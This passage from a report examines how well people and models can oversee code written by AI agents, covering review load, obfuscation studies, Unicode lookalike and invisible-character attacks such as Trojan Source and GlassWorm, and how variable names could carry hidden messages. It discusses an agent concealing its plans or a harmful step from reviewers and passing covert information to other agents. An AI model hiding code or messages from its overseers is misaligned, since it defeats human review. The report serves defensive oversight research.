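| Human and AI | 4,034 | 12.01% | 31.09% |

The shares here come from the paper's counts. Its text gives 40.34% for reviewed pull requests with both human and AI reviewers, which would bring the shares to a total of 109%. The correct figure, based on the counts, is 31.09%.

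A person visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of the agents' pull requests. This figure understates human oversight because Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone read it carefully and approved it. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, visible human review was about equally uncommon for the two groups, at 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

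In those projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Among reviewed pull requests, 8% of agents' were reviewed only by humans, compared with 25% of people's. A reviewer who tells an agent to fix something may have read the code closely, or may only be passing on an error message. The remaining comments include brief remarks such as "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me), so the number of comments is a poor measure of how much people understood.

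Agarwal and colleagues found a more encouraging trend in another collection of GitHub projects. The share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% in early 2026. The two findings don't directly conflict, because the 61% figure includes pull requests that never merged, which maintainers may have had little reason to discuss.

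This trend is the opposite of the one at the company, where human review declined. That may be because the company built automatic approval to reach an output target, while open-source maintainers had grown warier of unsolicited code. Neither study tests this explanation. The GitHub results also depend on how researchers define a review. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes got more independent review than people's if the developer who had started the agent counted as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counted as the author.

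### Why studies disagree about the size of agents' changes

The amount of reading also depends on whether agents submit larger changes than people do, and published studies have reached opposite conclusions. The answer can depend on which agents a study includes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people and found no overall difference in lines changed. Claude Code and Devin made larger changes than people, but GitHub Copilot made smaller ones, and these differences largely cancelled out.

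The paper measured the differences with Cliff's delta, the probability that a randomly chosen agent change is larger than a randomly chosen human one, minus the probability that it is smaller. The value was 0.287 for Claude and −0.174 for Copilot. Ignoring ties, this means that Claude's change would be larger than the human one about 64% of the time, and Copilot's about 41% of the time.

Overall results therefore depend on the mix of agents in the dataset. OpenAI's Codex opened 6,057 of the 9,428 agent pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected, and Claude Code opened only 219. At the company, where Claude Code had become the main tool, AI-labelled pull requests changed about 56% more lines than others after the new target, controlling for author and time. The two results are consistent, but neither study can separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the tasks people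 give it.

That distinction may also explain why agents' pull requests can be ordinary in size even though their patches for real bugs are longer than the reference solutions, as noted in the first section. Developers in the open-source projects often used agents for documentation, dependency updates and tests. These tasks are smaller, so an agent could write more code for each one than a person would and still produce pull requests of average length.

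### A theory of how volume wears review down

Trends like these don't show what is happening to reviewers. To propose an explanation, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions, filtered them for relevance, and analysed a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached supporting quotes. The researchers then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. The result is a causal diagram with 26 factors, such as review load and code quality, and 67 relationships between them. One line of the argument runs as follows:

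1. Agents write more code, which increases the load on each reviewer.
2. Under a heavier load, reviewers read less deeply, partly to save time and partly because long hours of reviewing tire and discourage them.
3. Shallow reading finds fewer faults and leaves reviewers with a weaker understanding of the code.
4. Weaker understanding makes the next review harder.

The polish of model-written code can also make reviewers less careful, which is close to Spinellis's worry about plausible-looking faults. The code can also arrive without a clear reason for working the way it does, so the reviewer has to work out what it was meant to do before judging whether it does that.

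The diagram also includes factors that work in the opposite direction. Reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely, which is consistent with the eye-tracking experiment, where people spent longer on passages labelled as AI-generated. A team can also set rules that reserve human attention for risky changes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that agents do not by themselves make review better or worse, and that the outcome depends on the reviewers' skill and how the team organises review.

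The theory's proposals still need testing. Its sources show what people who write about code review believe, and they over-represent early adopters and companies with something to sell. The trends at the company fit the theory's second step, since reviewers there faced more pull requests and approved more of them without comment. But the company also introduced AI reviewers during the same period, and people may have commented less because the AI had already made the obvious comments. The rise in human review on GitHub suggests that more agent changes don't always lead to shallower review, although it shows only that reviews took place, not how deep they were.

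### Who pays for the review

An agent saves time for the person who submits its code, but someone else may have to work out whether the code is right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed over 20 AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% reported an increase in the number needing review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they don't establish how common the problem is among developers generally.

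The respondents also wanted more explanation for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, even when all the automated tests passed. The gap was widest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. For a human-written refactoring, 52.3% said they would probably accept the change without further explanation, compared with 19.7% for an AI-written one. Tests can easily miss a subtle change in behaviour, so the reviewer has to rely on someone having checked. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the questions about human-written changes always came first and the AI question was worded slightly differently.

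Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a submission lacks a rationale, evidence that it works, or a person who will take responsibility for it. Reviewers can refuse to do that work. Nearly 65% of respondents said that a vague, AI-generated description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review, and 51% said the same of a very large change that the submitter hadn't divided into clear parts. Refusing returns the work to the submitter, and projects can formalize this by limiting the size of changes, which a later section considers.

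Newcomers may also suffer. Some respondents had stopped writing long, educational comments on pull requests that looked like unedited AI output, and a beginner who had worked hard on a change could be mistaken for someone who hadn't. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 open-source projects by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was about 18% lower than it would have been without the influx of AI-generated contributions. The drop could reflect worse submissions, stricter reviewers or both.

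### How a team loses track of its own system

Reviewing code is one of the main ways engineers learn about parts of a system they didn't write. If agents write the code and reviewers only skim it, a team can end up responsible for software that none of its members understands. Agarwal and colleagues call this comprehension debt. In their theory, it can build up even when reviewers pay close attention, if they consider only the purpose and overall design of changes and leave the details to automated tools.

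*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a position paper without data of its own, describes how this could weaken oversight over time. In its main example, a web application has a rule that all database queries must go through one part of the code. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue. The agent stores results in memory for reuse, but it fetches them by querying the database directly from another part of the code. The code passes its tests and the catalogue gets faster. The diff shows a new import and a query, which look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

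According to the paper, reviewers who miss such changes are more likely to miss the next one, because the system no longer works the way they think it does. The proposed remedy is to write down the system's design rules in a form that software can check, record the agent's plans and actions, and show the reviewer where these conflict with the rules. In the example, the agent's recorded plan is to query the database directly for speed.

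The example depends on the agent stating its plan openly, which an agent that wanted to avoid scrutiny might not do. An engineer who knew the rule could also catch the violation in the diff, because the query is visible there. The reviewer lacks knowledge of the system, which a clearer diff wouldn't supply. Once someone has written the rule down, a simple automatic check may be enough to enforce it, but many of the assumptions a system depends on are known only to the people who built it.

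There is little direct evidence of how quickly teams lose this knowledge. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students did worse on questions about their own code after using an agent, but they were working individually on a small project. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, developers extended code that other people had written, either with or without AI. They were all new to the code, so the experiment couldn't detect the loss of knowledge that a team once had. A better test would be to follow working teams for a year or more and regularly ask their engineers to predict what their system would do in specific situations.

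## Obfuscated code: what makes a program hard to follow

A reviewer who has plenty of time and knows the system well can still fail if the code is hard to follow. Obfuscation means changing a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Software companies do it to protect their products from copying, and malware authors do it to conceal what their programs do. Researchers use it to find out what readers depend on, by making a program harder to read in controlled steps and seeing where people and models begin to fail.

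### Names, data and control flow

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts 19 obfuscation techniques into three classes. Layout obfuscation changes the surface of the code, for example by replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones or deleting comments. Data-flow obfuscation changes how the program stores and computes values, for example by writing a constant as a sum. Control-flow obfuscation reorders the steps or adds branches that never run.

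The voucher function from the first section can illustrate all three. This is the clear version again:

```python
def discounted_price(price, voucher):
    return max(price - voucher, 0)
```

And this is an obfuscated version:

```python
def f(a, b):
    s = 7 - 6
    while s:
        if s == 1:
            c = a - b
            s = 2 if c > 0 else 3
        elif s == 2:
            return c
        else:
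            return 9 - 3 * 3
```

The names no longer refer to prices. The expression `7 - 6` stands for 1, and `9 - 3 * 3` stands for 0. The variable `s` determines which step runs next, so the reader has to keep track of its value instead of reading from top to bottom. It starts at 1, which makes the program compute the difference, and then becomes 2 if the difference is positive or 3 if it isn't. The function returns the difference in one case and zero in the other, as the clear version does.

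Programmers call this use of a variable like `s` control-flow flattening. It adds four decision points, which raises the function's cyclomatic complexity from 1 to 5. Renaming alone would have left the complexity at 1, so a structural count can detect some kinds of obfuscation but not others.

Virtualization goes further than flattening by turning the program into a list of made-up instructions and adding a small interpreter to run them. The reader has to understand the interpreter before the instructions make sense. All these techniques leave the code visible, unlike the invisible characters covered in the next section.

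### What theory rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no systematic method can correctly decide any non-trivial property of behaviour for every program, a result now called Rice's theorem. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Whether a function can return a negative price is a property of its behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text, such as whether the function contains an `if`, which a simple search can check.

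To prove this, suppose a checker could always answer the question about negative prices. For any program P, we could write a discount function that runs P and then returns −1. The function returns a negative price if P finishes and never returns anything if P runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether P finishes, but Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

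The theorem still leaves plenty of room for ordinary review. The clear voucher function is easy to judge, and a checker that may answer "don't know" never has to be wrong. A tool can also warn about every function it can't prove safe, though some of the warnings will be false alarms. If a function has limited inputs and a limited running time, a reviewer could in principle test every input. But a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and checking a billion a second would take about 585 years.

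Cryptographers have studied how well an author can hide what a program does. They call the ideal form of obfuscation a virtual black box, meaning that having the obfuscated code is no more useful than being able to run the program and look at its outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, proves that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

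A simplified version of their argument uses a program with two modes. In password mode, it returns a secret number if the user enters a secret password, and zero otherwise. In test mode, the user enters the text of another program. The first program then runs the second with the secret password as input and returns 1 if the second outputs the secret number.

Someone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed it to its own test mode and get a 1. Someone who can only run the program has no code to feed in and no realistic chance of guessing a long password, so to them the program looks the same as a dummy whose password mode always returns 0. The code therefore always reveals a fact that running the program doesn't.

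This does little to help a reviewer who is struggling with a particular function. Barak and colleagues proved their point with contrived programs and left open whether large classes of ordinary programs could be ideally obfuscated. They also proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. This standard requires that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, no efficient reader can tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

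If the clear and obscure voucher functions were padded to the same size, an obfuscator that met this standard would hide which one the author had written, but not necessarily what the function does. One very slow way to meet the standard is to find and output the smallest program with the same behaviour, and for the voucher function that program might be quite readable. Cryptographers have since proposed constructions that are efficient in theory, but their security depends on unproven assumptions and they are far too slow for everyday software. A related standard, best-possible obfuscation, requires the output to leak no more than any other program of similar size with the same behaviour.

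No reader, not even a more capable model, can therefore be guaranteed to understand arbitrary code. But a reviewer can reject any change she can't follow, so the author has to make the change understandable. A later section considers restrictions on what authors may write, which apply the same idea before the code is written.

### Looking for faults in obfuscated code

Li and colleagues tested how much ordinary obfuscation hinders real readers, a question that theory leaves open. They used 565 files in C, C++, Python and Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), each containing a known security vulnerability. GPT-4o wrote twelve obfuscated versions of each file, and 15 models then looked for vulnerabilities in the originals and the obfuscated versions. A model succeeded if its report included the right type of vulnerability.

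| Language | Found in the original | Lost after obfuscation | Gained after obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% |

The first column of figures averages the 15 models' success rates. The second gives the share of all comparisons in which a model found the vulnerability only in the original code, and the third gives the share in which the model found it only in the obfuscated version.

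The total number of successes changed little because gains nearly made up for losses, but the effect on individual files was large. Models found only 19% of the vulnerabilities in the original C++ files, so the loss of 9.2 percentage points means they missed about half of what they had found before obfuscation. For Solidity, obfuscation made them miss less than a fifth.

Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes helps by removing misleading surface cues. A similar pattern would appear if a model's answers depended on incidental features of the text, because any rewrite would then change some right answers to wrong ones and some wrong answers to right ones. Rewriting the files without making them harder to read would help distinguish the two explanations. GPT-4o may also have accidentally altered or removed some of the vulnerabilities.

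The techniques differed widely in their effects. On the C and C++ files, virtualization defeated detection about 80% of the time in the worst case, by the paper's measure, while changes to names and layout generally did less harm. Li and colleagues also gave 40 of the files to two coding agents running on versions of GPT-5. The agents found more vulnerabilities than most of the models did on their own, but also had trouble with virtualized code. The paper is inconsistent on whether larger models handle obfuscation better, so it gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear with scale.

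Models often reported that something was wrong with obfuscated code even when they couldn't identify the fault. When any warning counted as a success, one Qwen model's score on the C files rose from 39% to 80% after renaming. But every file contained a vulnerability, so a model that treated all strange-looking code as faulty would have scored perfectly on this measure. A test of monitorability would also need files without vulnerabilities, to see how many the model correctly judged safe.

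### People and models on the same code

In June 2026, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier experiment. The task was to read a short function in Python or JavaScript, together with an input, and predict the exact output. There were 20 functions, all under 15 lines long, and each came in an original and four obfuscated versions. These are the shares of right answers for the students and for the two best models:

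| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Flattened control flow | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Meaningless names and flattening | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Meaningless names made almost no difference to these two models, but misleading ones lowered their scores by 11 or 12 percentage points. The models evidently used names that seemed informative and worked from the logic when the names were meaningless. The students lost only about two points with either kind of renaming and had more trouble with flattening.

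The students with the most programming experience did better with misleading names than with the original ones (55.6% versus 40.5%). Le and colleagues take this as a sign that these students were reading the structure of the code, though the result comes from a small subgroup of undergraduates. No model showed this pattern.

The other five models got under 24% right on every version, so obfuscation could not lower their scores much. All seven models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and their scores are averages over 21 kinds of prompt. Some of those prompts demanded a quick answer, and one limited the model to 50 tokens (words or word fragments). The two best models did far worse under tight token limits, so legibility depends on how much time the reader has, whether the reader is a model or a person.

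Le and colleagues also checked whether students and models failed on the same tasks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two readers rank the tasks' difficulty identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For the four models trained to reason step by step, the correlation with the students was between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three, it was at most 0.10 and not statistically significant.

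Le and colleagues regard this similarity as an advantage, because a model whose failures resemble a person's is easier to supervise. But when a model and a person review the same change and tend to fail on the same code, the second reader adds less protection than an independent one would. If each misses 30% of faults, two independent readers would both miss only 9%, while two who always failed on the same faults would still miss 30%. The correlations here are moderate, so the true figure would probably lie between the two.

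### How far models rely on names

The clearest evidence that models rely on names comes from *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026), which describes an attempt to reduce that reliance. The researchers gave a model a Java function called `binomialCoefficient`, which counts the ways to choose some items from a larger set. The model recognised the name and used the well-known formula to get its answer, paying little attention to the code. When the researchers obfuscated the function, the model worked through the loop step by step and got the same answer. The shortcut was harmless here because the name was accurate, but it would have failed if the function had contained a bug.

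Rong and colleagues then tested four open models on Java versions of two sets of short programs, HumanEval-X and CruxEval-X. The models had to judge whether statements about a program's output were true or false. Obfuscation lowered every model's accuracy on both sets by 6 to 12 points.

Their remedy changes the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A separate program first analyses the code for statements that depend on the input and also affect the output. In a voucher function, the subtraction would qualify, but a line that only writes to a log wouldn't. The method then increases the attention on those statements:

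**new weight of token k ∝ A(k) × (p(k) + ε)^β**

Here *A(k)* is the model's original attention to token *k*, *p(k)* is the token's relevance according to the analysis, β sets the strength of the steering, and ε is a small constant that keeps the attention to irrelevant tokens from dropping to zero. ∝ means the method rescales the results so that they add up to one. The method adjusts only some of the model's attention weights and doesn't change the code or retrain the model.

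The results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 show how much depended on the type of obfuscation:

| Change to the code | HumanEval-X | With steering | CruxEval-X | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – | 83.1% | – |
| Meaningless names | 40.2% | 78.3% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| Added code with no effect | 70.5% | 76.8% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Flattened control flow | 73.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% | 76.1% |
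| Extra function calls | 72.0% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 83.0% |

Renaming lowered scores by 36 points on HumanEval-X, several times as much as any other change, but by only 9 points on CruxEval-X. A likely reason is that HumanEval-X functions have descriptive names, whereas an example from CruxEval-X is called `f`, so renaming removed less information there.

The questions were true-or-false, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Poor understanding alone shouldn't push a model below that, which makes the 40.2% hard to interpret. The model may also have favoured one answer or failed more often to give a usable one.

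Steering recovered the whole loss from renaming without restoring any names, so the code still contained the information the model needed, but the model hadn't been using it well. Steering also made the model explain its reasoning more often, which may explain the scores that were higher than those on the original code. It didn't help when the difficulty was inside a single expression, such as a sum rewritten with bitwise operations, because pointing to the right line doesn't make that line easier to work out.

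More capable models may depend less on names. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate short functions from four languages into Python and ran tests on the translations. With obfuscated input, GPT-4.1's success rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.0%. Qwen3-Coder-30B's went from 88.3% to 90.5%, though the paper's text describes this as a small fall. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, one of the weaker models, fell from 71.8% to 59.6%.

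A model can translate code piece by piece without working out its purpose, so translation is a lenient test of understanding. The prompts also specified the name of the finished function, so renaming identifiers in the source didn't necessarily remove the most informative name. None of the five obfuscation methods flattened the control flow. The results make it unlikely that strong models are helpless without good names, but they don't show that such models could answer a safety question about heavily obfuscated code.

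Wen and colleagues also had each model clean up the obfuscated code before translating it, and six of the seven did worse. In one case, the cleaned-up version of a Java function that adds up a list stopped one item too early. So if a reviewer asks a model to tidy a confusing change before she reads it, the version she reads may behave differently from the one she approves. It is safer to test and merge the tidied version instead of the original.

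In these experiments, names made a large difference to some small models, particularly when they answered without much reasoning, and false names misled some models that coped well with meaningless ones. It is uncertain how far this applies to the agents companies now use, because the newest models tested were GPT-5 versions from 2025, and they were tested on only 40 files.

### Obscurity that nobody intended

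Code can become obscure without anyone trying to hide anything. The obscure voucher function from the first section, which has no branches, resembles a real speed optimisation. In languages such as C, programmers sometimes avoid branches because a processor loses time when it predicts the wrong one. An agent told to make a program as fast as possible could write such code for the same reason.

Trying to save tokens could also make code denser. Model providers usually charge by the token, and an agent that writes fewer tokens finishes sooner. Leaving out comments or packing several steps into one expression reduces the count. Shortening names often saves little, because a common word such as `price` is often already a single token.

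Training that rewards a model only for passing tests creates a subtler pressure. The clear, long and obscure voucher functions all pass the same tests, so they all earn the same reward. This won't make a model write obscure code by itself, but it also won't correct the model if its style starts to drift. Drift becomes more likely if the developer also rewards speed or brevity, or if convoluted code is an easier way to pass. Developers can add a reward for answers that are easy to check, which a later section covers.

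Agents also have some reason to write clear code, because they have to read code that they or other agents wrote earlier. If meaningful names help models understand a function, as they did on HumanEval-X, cryptic code makes an agent's own later work harder. Training on long projects, where the model has to build on its earlier code, might therefore lead to clearer code without the developer asking for it. This is only a plausible expectation, and the effect would weaken as models learned to understand code without meaningful names.

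The studies in earlier sections offer only indirect evidence about whether agents' code is becoming more obscure. The problems they found, such as long patches and needless complexity, are signs of too much code in a familiar style, which is almost the opposite of compressed, unfamiliar code. The studies also don't show how one company's models change as it trains them more on test results. In the one comparison between generations, Doernenburg's anecdote about two versions of Sonnet, the later model wrote better code.

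The reason code is hard to follow matters less in deciding whether to reject a change than in deciding what to do afterwards. If an agent wrote confusing code to save time, the reviewer can ask for a clearer version and expect an improvement, but an agent that was hiding something could produce a tidier version that still hid it.

### The forecast that code will leave human style behind

In *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 7 October 2026), the MIT computer scientist Nir Shavit argues that readable code is a temporary phase. Today's models learned from code that people wrote, so their output has tidy names and sensible structure. He compares coding to chess and Go, where programs first imitated human play, then played millions of games against themselves and came to make moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. As models train to optimise instead of imitate, he expects them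 to find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly".

Shavit thinks programs will become "algorithmic objects": people will be able to test their behaviour but mostly won't understand how they work. Computer scientists would study them much as physicists study nature. He welcomes this because programmers would no longer have to write comments or keep code readable for human maintainers. He offers an argument but no data, and he doesn't say when he expects the change.

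The game analogy is better evidence that AI agents will write code with unfamiliar ideas than that their code will be unreadable. When a Go program makes a surprising move, every player can see where the stone went, even if experts struggle to explain why the move is good. A code reviewer mainly needs to know what the code does. An unfamiliar algorithm can still have clear names and a plain structure, and the reviewer may be able to confirm that it never returns a negative price without knowing how anyone thought of it.

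Games also have rules that fully determine who won, so a program can play against itself without a person judging the result. Software rarely has a specification that covers everything its users care about, and a program that passes every test can still overcharge a customer. Shavit's forecast is most plausible for narrow tasks that resemble games, such as making a sorting routine faster while keeping its output the same. For most business software, people will probably keep influencing how the code looks for as long as they have to decide whether it does what they wanted.

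The history of compilers gives Shavit some support, as one reader's comment on the essay suggests. Compilers translate languages such as C and Rust into machine instructions, and almost nobody reads the result. But a compiler works from source code that people can read, and it follows fixed rules that they can test on many programs. If an agent writes an unreadable program directly from a vague request, there may be no readable version to compare it with.

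Shavit responds to the safety problem by saying that people will rely on AI tools to establish whether code is correct and safe. He adds that the model that wrote a program can always analyse or change it later. This would help a team that wants to fix a bug or add a feature. It is much less reassuring when the model might be dishonest, because a model that had put a harmful step in a program could also leave that step out of its explanation.

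## Hidden characters and hidden messages in source code

Covert encoding means placing content in source code that its ordinary reader doesn't see or recognise. It differs from obfuscation, which makes code hard to follow but leaves all of it visible. Sometimes the file contains invisible or misleading characters, so the compiler reads something different from what the screen shows. In other cases the code is what it appears to be and works properly, but its author has used harmless choices, such as variable names, to carry a message. A simple program can find most hidden characters. Hidden messages are much harder to detect, though they don't change what the code does.

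### When the screen and the compiler disagree

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that most software follows, gives every character a number called a code point, which programmers write as U+ followed by digits in base 16. The compiler reads these numbers, but a reviewer sees only the shapes displayed on screen, and different code points can produce the same shape or no visible shape.

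One letter in this version of the voucher function is not what it seems:

```python
def discounted_price(price, voucher):
    рrice = max(price - voucher, 0)
    return price
```

The second line begins with the Cyrillic letter er (U+0440), while every other p is the Latin letter (U+0070). Python therefore stores the discounted price in a new variable, which the function never uses. The function returns the original price, so the voucher has no effect. A reviewer can't see this however carefully she reads, but a linter that looks for unused variables would probably flag the line.

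*Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's guidance for people who build programming tools, gives a similar example of a function in the C language that seems to fill a whole grid with zeros but fills only its diagonal. It also notes that some editors start a new line at a character that the compiler doesn't recognise as a line ending. If that character follows a comment, the editor may show a safety check on the next line, while the compiler treats the check as part of the comment and skips it.

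Unicode also includes invisible characters that control the direction of text, because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. These characters can rearrange a line on the screen without changing the order in which the compiler reads it. In one of Leroy and Davis's examples, an instruction appears to divide a number by 256 but actually multiplies it by 256.

Language teams began to deal with this in 2021, after researchers published attacks of this kind under the name Trojan Source. The Rust programming language project warned in a security advisory that reviewers could see different code from what the compiler used (Rust, 2021). In its example, a line appears to admit anyone whose access level is not "user", and a comment appears to follow. The compiler treats the apparent comment as part of the text it compares with the access level, so an ordinary user doesn't match and is also admitted.

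These mismatches also happen by accident. Leroy and Davis describe a programmer who starts typing a Russian name with the wrong keyboard setting, deletes the letters that look wrong and misses a Latin O. The program then fails to compile, and reading the code won't reveal why.

### How a check finds the characters

A check can find suspicious characters without understanding the program:

1. It reads the file's raw bytes and converts them to code points.
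2. It compares each code point with a list. A blocklist contains characters to reject, and an allowlist contains the only ones to accept.
3. If a character has legitimate uses, the check looks at where it occurs, such as in a comment or a name.
4. It reports the line and shows the character's number in place of the character.
5. It blocks the change until someone removes the character or approves an exception.

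In the voucher function, the ordinary `price` begins with a Latin letter (U+0070) and the lookalike with a Cyrillic one (U+0440), so an allowlist of basic Latin characters would catch the lookalike.

The GCC compiler applies the third step to direction characters. A character that changes the direction of text should have a partner that restores it. If a comment or string ends before the partner appears, the change can affect the surrounding code. By default GCC warns about such unpaired characters, and a stricter setting warns about any direction character, according to a developer's explanation quoted in LWN's *Malcolm* (2022). The fourth step also mattered. David Malcolm, who worked on the warning, had trouble understanding its first results because they reproduced the misleading lines. GCC now prints the hidden characters in a visible form, LWN reports.

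A blocklist is easy to write but catches only the characters its author thought of. Kitware's *reject_bidi.rs* rejects added lines that contain any of nine direction characters. The list omits the right-to-left mark, which causes the misleading multiplication in Leroy and Davis's example. Another of their examples needs no special characters. A loop appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last, but the compiler reads the two letters in the opposite order, so the loop never runs. A check on added lines also can't find characters already in the project, which is one reason to search the whole codebase, as Red Hat (2022) did with its own.

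The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, chose an allowlist after a colleague tricked them. He submitted a large script cleanup that replaced one letter in a web address with an identical-looking one. No reviewer or automated check noticed, according to curl's *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025). GitHub's diff marked the line as changed, but a reader couldn't see what had changed. The project now scans every file and rejects all characters beyond the basic Latin set, apart from a short list of exceptions. This was practical because almost all of curl's files already used only basic characters.

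Projects that use other alphabets need a more selective method. Leroy and Davis recommend computing a "skeleton" for each name, designed so that names that look alike share the same one. The tool then warns about any two names that share a skeleton but are different to the compiler. The two spellings of `price` would trigger this warning, but a Russian name with no Latin lookalike wouldn't. Checking whether a name mixes alphabets is less reliable, because some English-looking names consist entirely of Cyrillic letters. Comparing names wouldn't have helped curl, though, because the false letter was in a web address.

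Leroy and Davis also advise against banning direction characters, which code containing Arabic or Hebrew text may need in order to display correctly. They recommend that code editors keep each name, string and comment in its proper place on the line, whichever direction its text runs. For tools that show only plain text, a converter can remove misleading direction characters and insert correct ones. A check can also exempt particular files, as the Git project's *check directional formatting* script does with translation files, where such characters are most likely to be legitimate.

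GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced a warning for characters that change the direction of text. GitHub (2025) added another for hidden text, noting that AI in particular may interpret such code differently from how it appears. A model receives the characters themselves, so it may read text that a person can't see, including instructions. A person and a model reviewing the same file may therefore be judging different content.

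### GlassWorm

Attackers used invisible characters on a large scale in 2025 and 2026, in a campaign that researchers named GlassWorm. It was discovered in October 2025 on Open VSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions. The security company Koi noticed one extension behaving abnormally, and seven turned out to be infected, according to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*.

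Two weeks later the campaign reached GitHub. A developer found changes he hadn't made in several of his projects, although the project history named him as the author. According to Makari's *The Return of the Invisible Threat*, published by the security company Aikido, the changes included realistic new features and bug fixes in the style of each project. Each change also ended with the same visible line of code, which ran a program written in invisible characters inside a string that looked empty.

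The invisible program could not run without the visible line, so Aikido searched GitHub for that line and found more infected projects. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) reports that a similar search found at least 151 when the attackers returned in March 2026. The true number was higher because many infected projects had already disappeared.

Makari found that neither GitHub's website nor the editor VS Code showed a warning in the October attack, though GitHub had announced its hidden-text warning five months earlier. Endor Labs, another security company, points out that the warnings introduced after 2021 targeted direction characters. GlassWorm instead used variation selectors, which normally determine which form of a character is displayed. An allowlist like curl's would have rejected them in any file that wasn't exempt, even if nobody had foreseen this use.

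Makari suspects that the attackers used a language model to write the innocent-looking edits, because tailoring so many by hand would have been impractical. He has no direct evidence for this, and suggests that they may instead have adapted changes from the projects' own histories. Either way, people ran the campaign, so it isn't evidence that coding agents hide programs on their own initiative.

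### How much a choice of names could carry

Steganography hides the existence of a message, while encryption makes a message unreadable without hiding that it exists. Ordinary code leaves room for steganography because programmers make many choices that don't affect what the program does. For example, the voucher function would work just as well if its inputs were called `cost` and `coupon`.

Suppose a file contains 40 names, and the author has four equally acceptable choices for each. Picking one of four options conveys two bits of information, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. The most that all 40 names could carry is:

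**40 × log₂(4) = 40 × 2 = 80 bits**

That is enough for ten characters of plain text at eight bits each. A 128-bit encryption key would need 64 such names, so a large code change could in principle hold one.

The figure is an upper bound because real choices are rarely equal. Suppose that programmers would pick the most natural of the four names 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An author who wants the names to look typical has to keep to those frequencies. The average information per name is then the entropy of the choice:

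**−(0.85 × log₂ 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.85 bits**

Forty names would carry about 34 bits instead of 80. The names also have to be consistent, which reduces the capacity further, since an input named `cost` in one place will usually have the same name elsewhere. Strict naming conventions reduce it even more.

A message like this doesn't make the program's behaviour harder to check, so the reviewer can still establish that the price never falls below zero. But she can't tell from the code alone whether its author is also passing information to someone else, such as another agent or an outsider who can read the project. A check for forbidden characters would find nothing, because each name is a reasonable choice.

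### What formatting and rewriting remove

An automatic formatter rewrites the layout of code according to fixed rules. It would change the spacing in this function:

```python
def discounted_price( price,voucher ):
    return max( price-voucher,0 )
```

The result is the clear version from the first section, and any other spacing the author might have used would lead to the same result. The spacing can't carry a message after that, because it no longer depends on what the author chose. But a formatter wouldn't touch this version:

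```python
def discounted_price(cost, coupon):
    return max(cost - coupon, 0)
```

If the file with 40 names also offered 30 layout choices with two options each, those choices could carry another 30 × log₂(2) = 30 bits, for a total of 110. A formatter that fixed all 30 choices would leave the 80 bits in the names. One that let programmers decide some of them, such as where to put blank lines, would leave a little more. Formatters also generally keep the wording of comments and the order of functions.

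Removing the information in the names requires renaming. A program could replace them with `v1`, `v2` and so on in order of appearance, but this would destroy the meaning that many readers depend on along with the message. A trusted second model could instead choose new, meaningful names, which works to the extent that its choices don't depend on the original ones. A model that mostly kept the original names would preserve most of the message. Some names have to stay because other programs use them.

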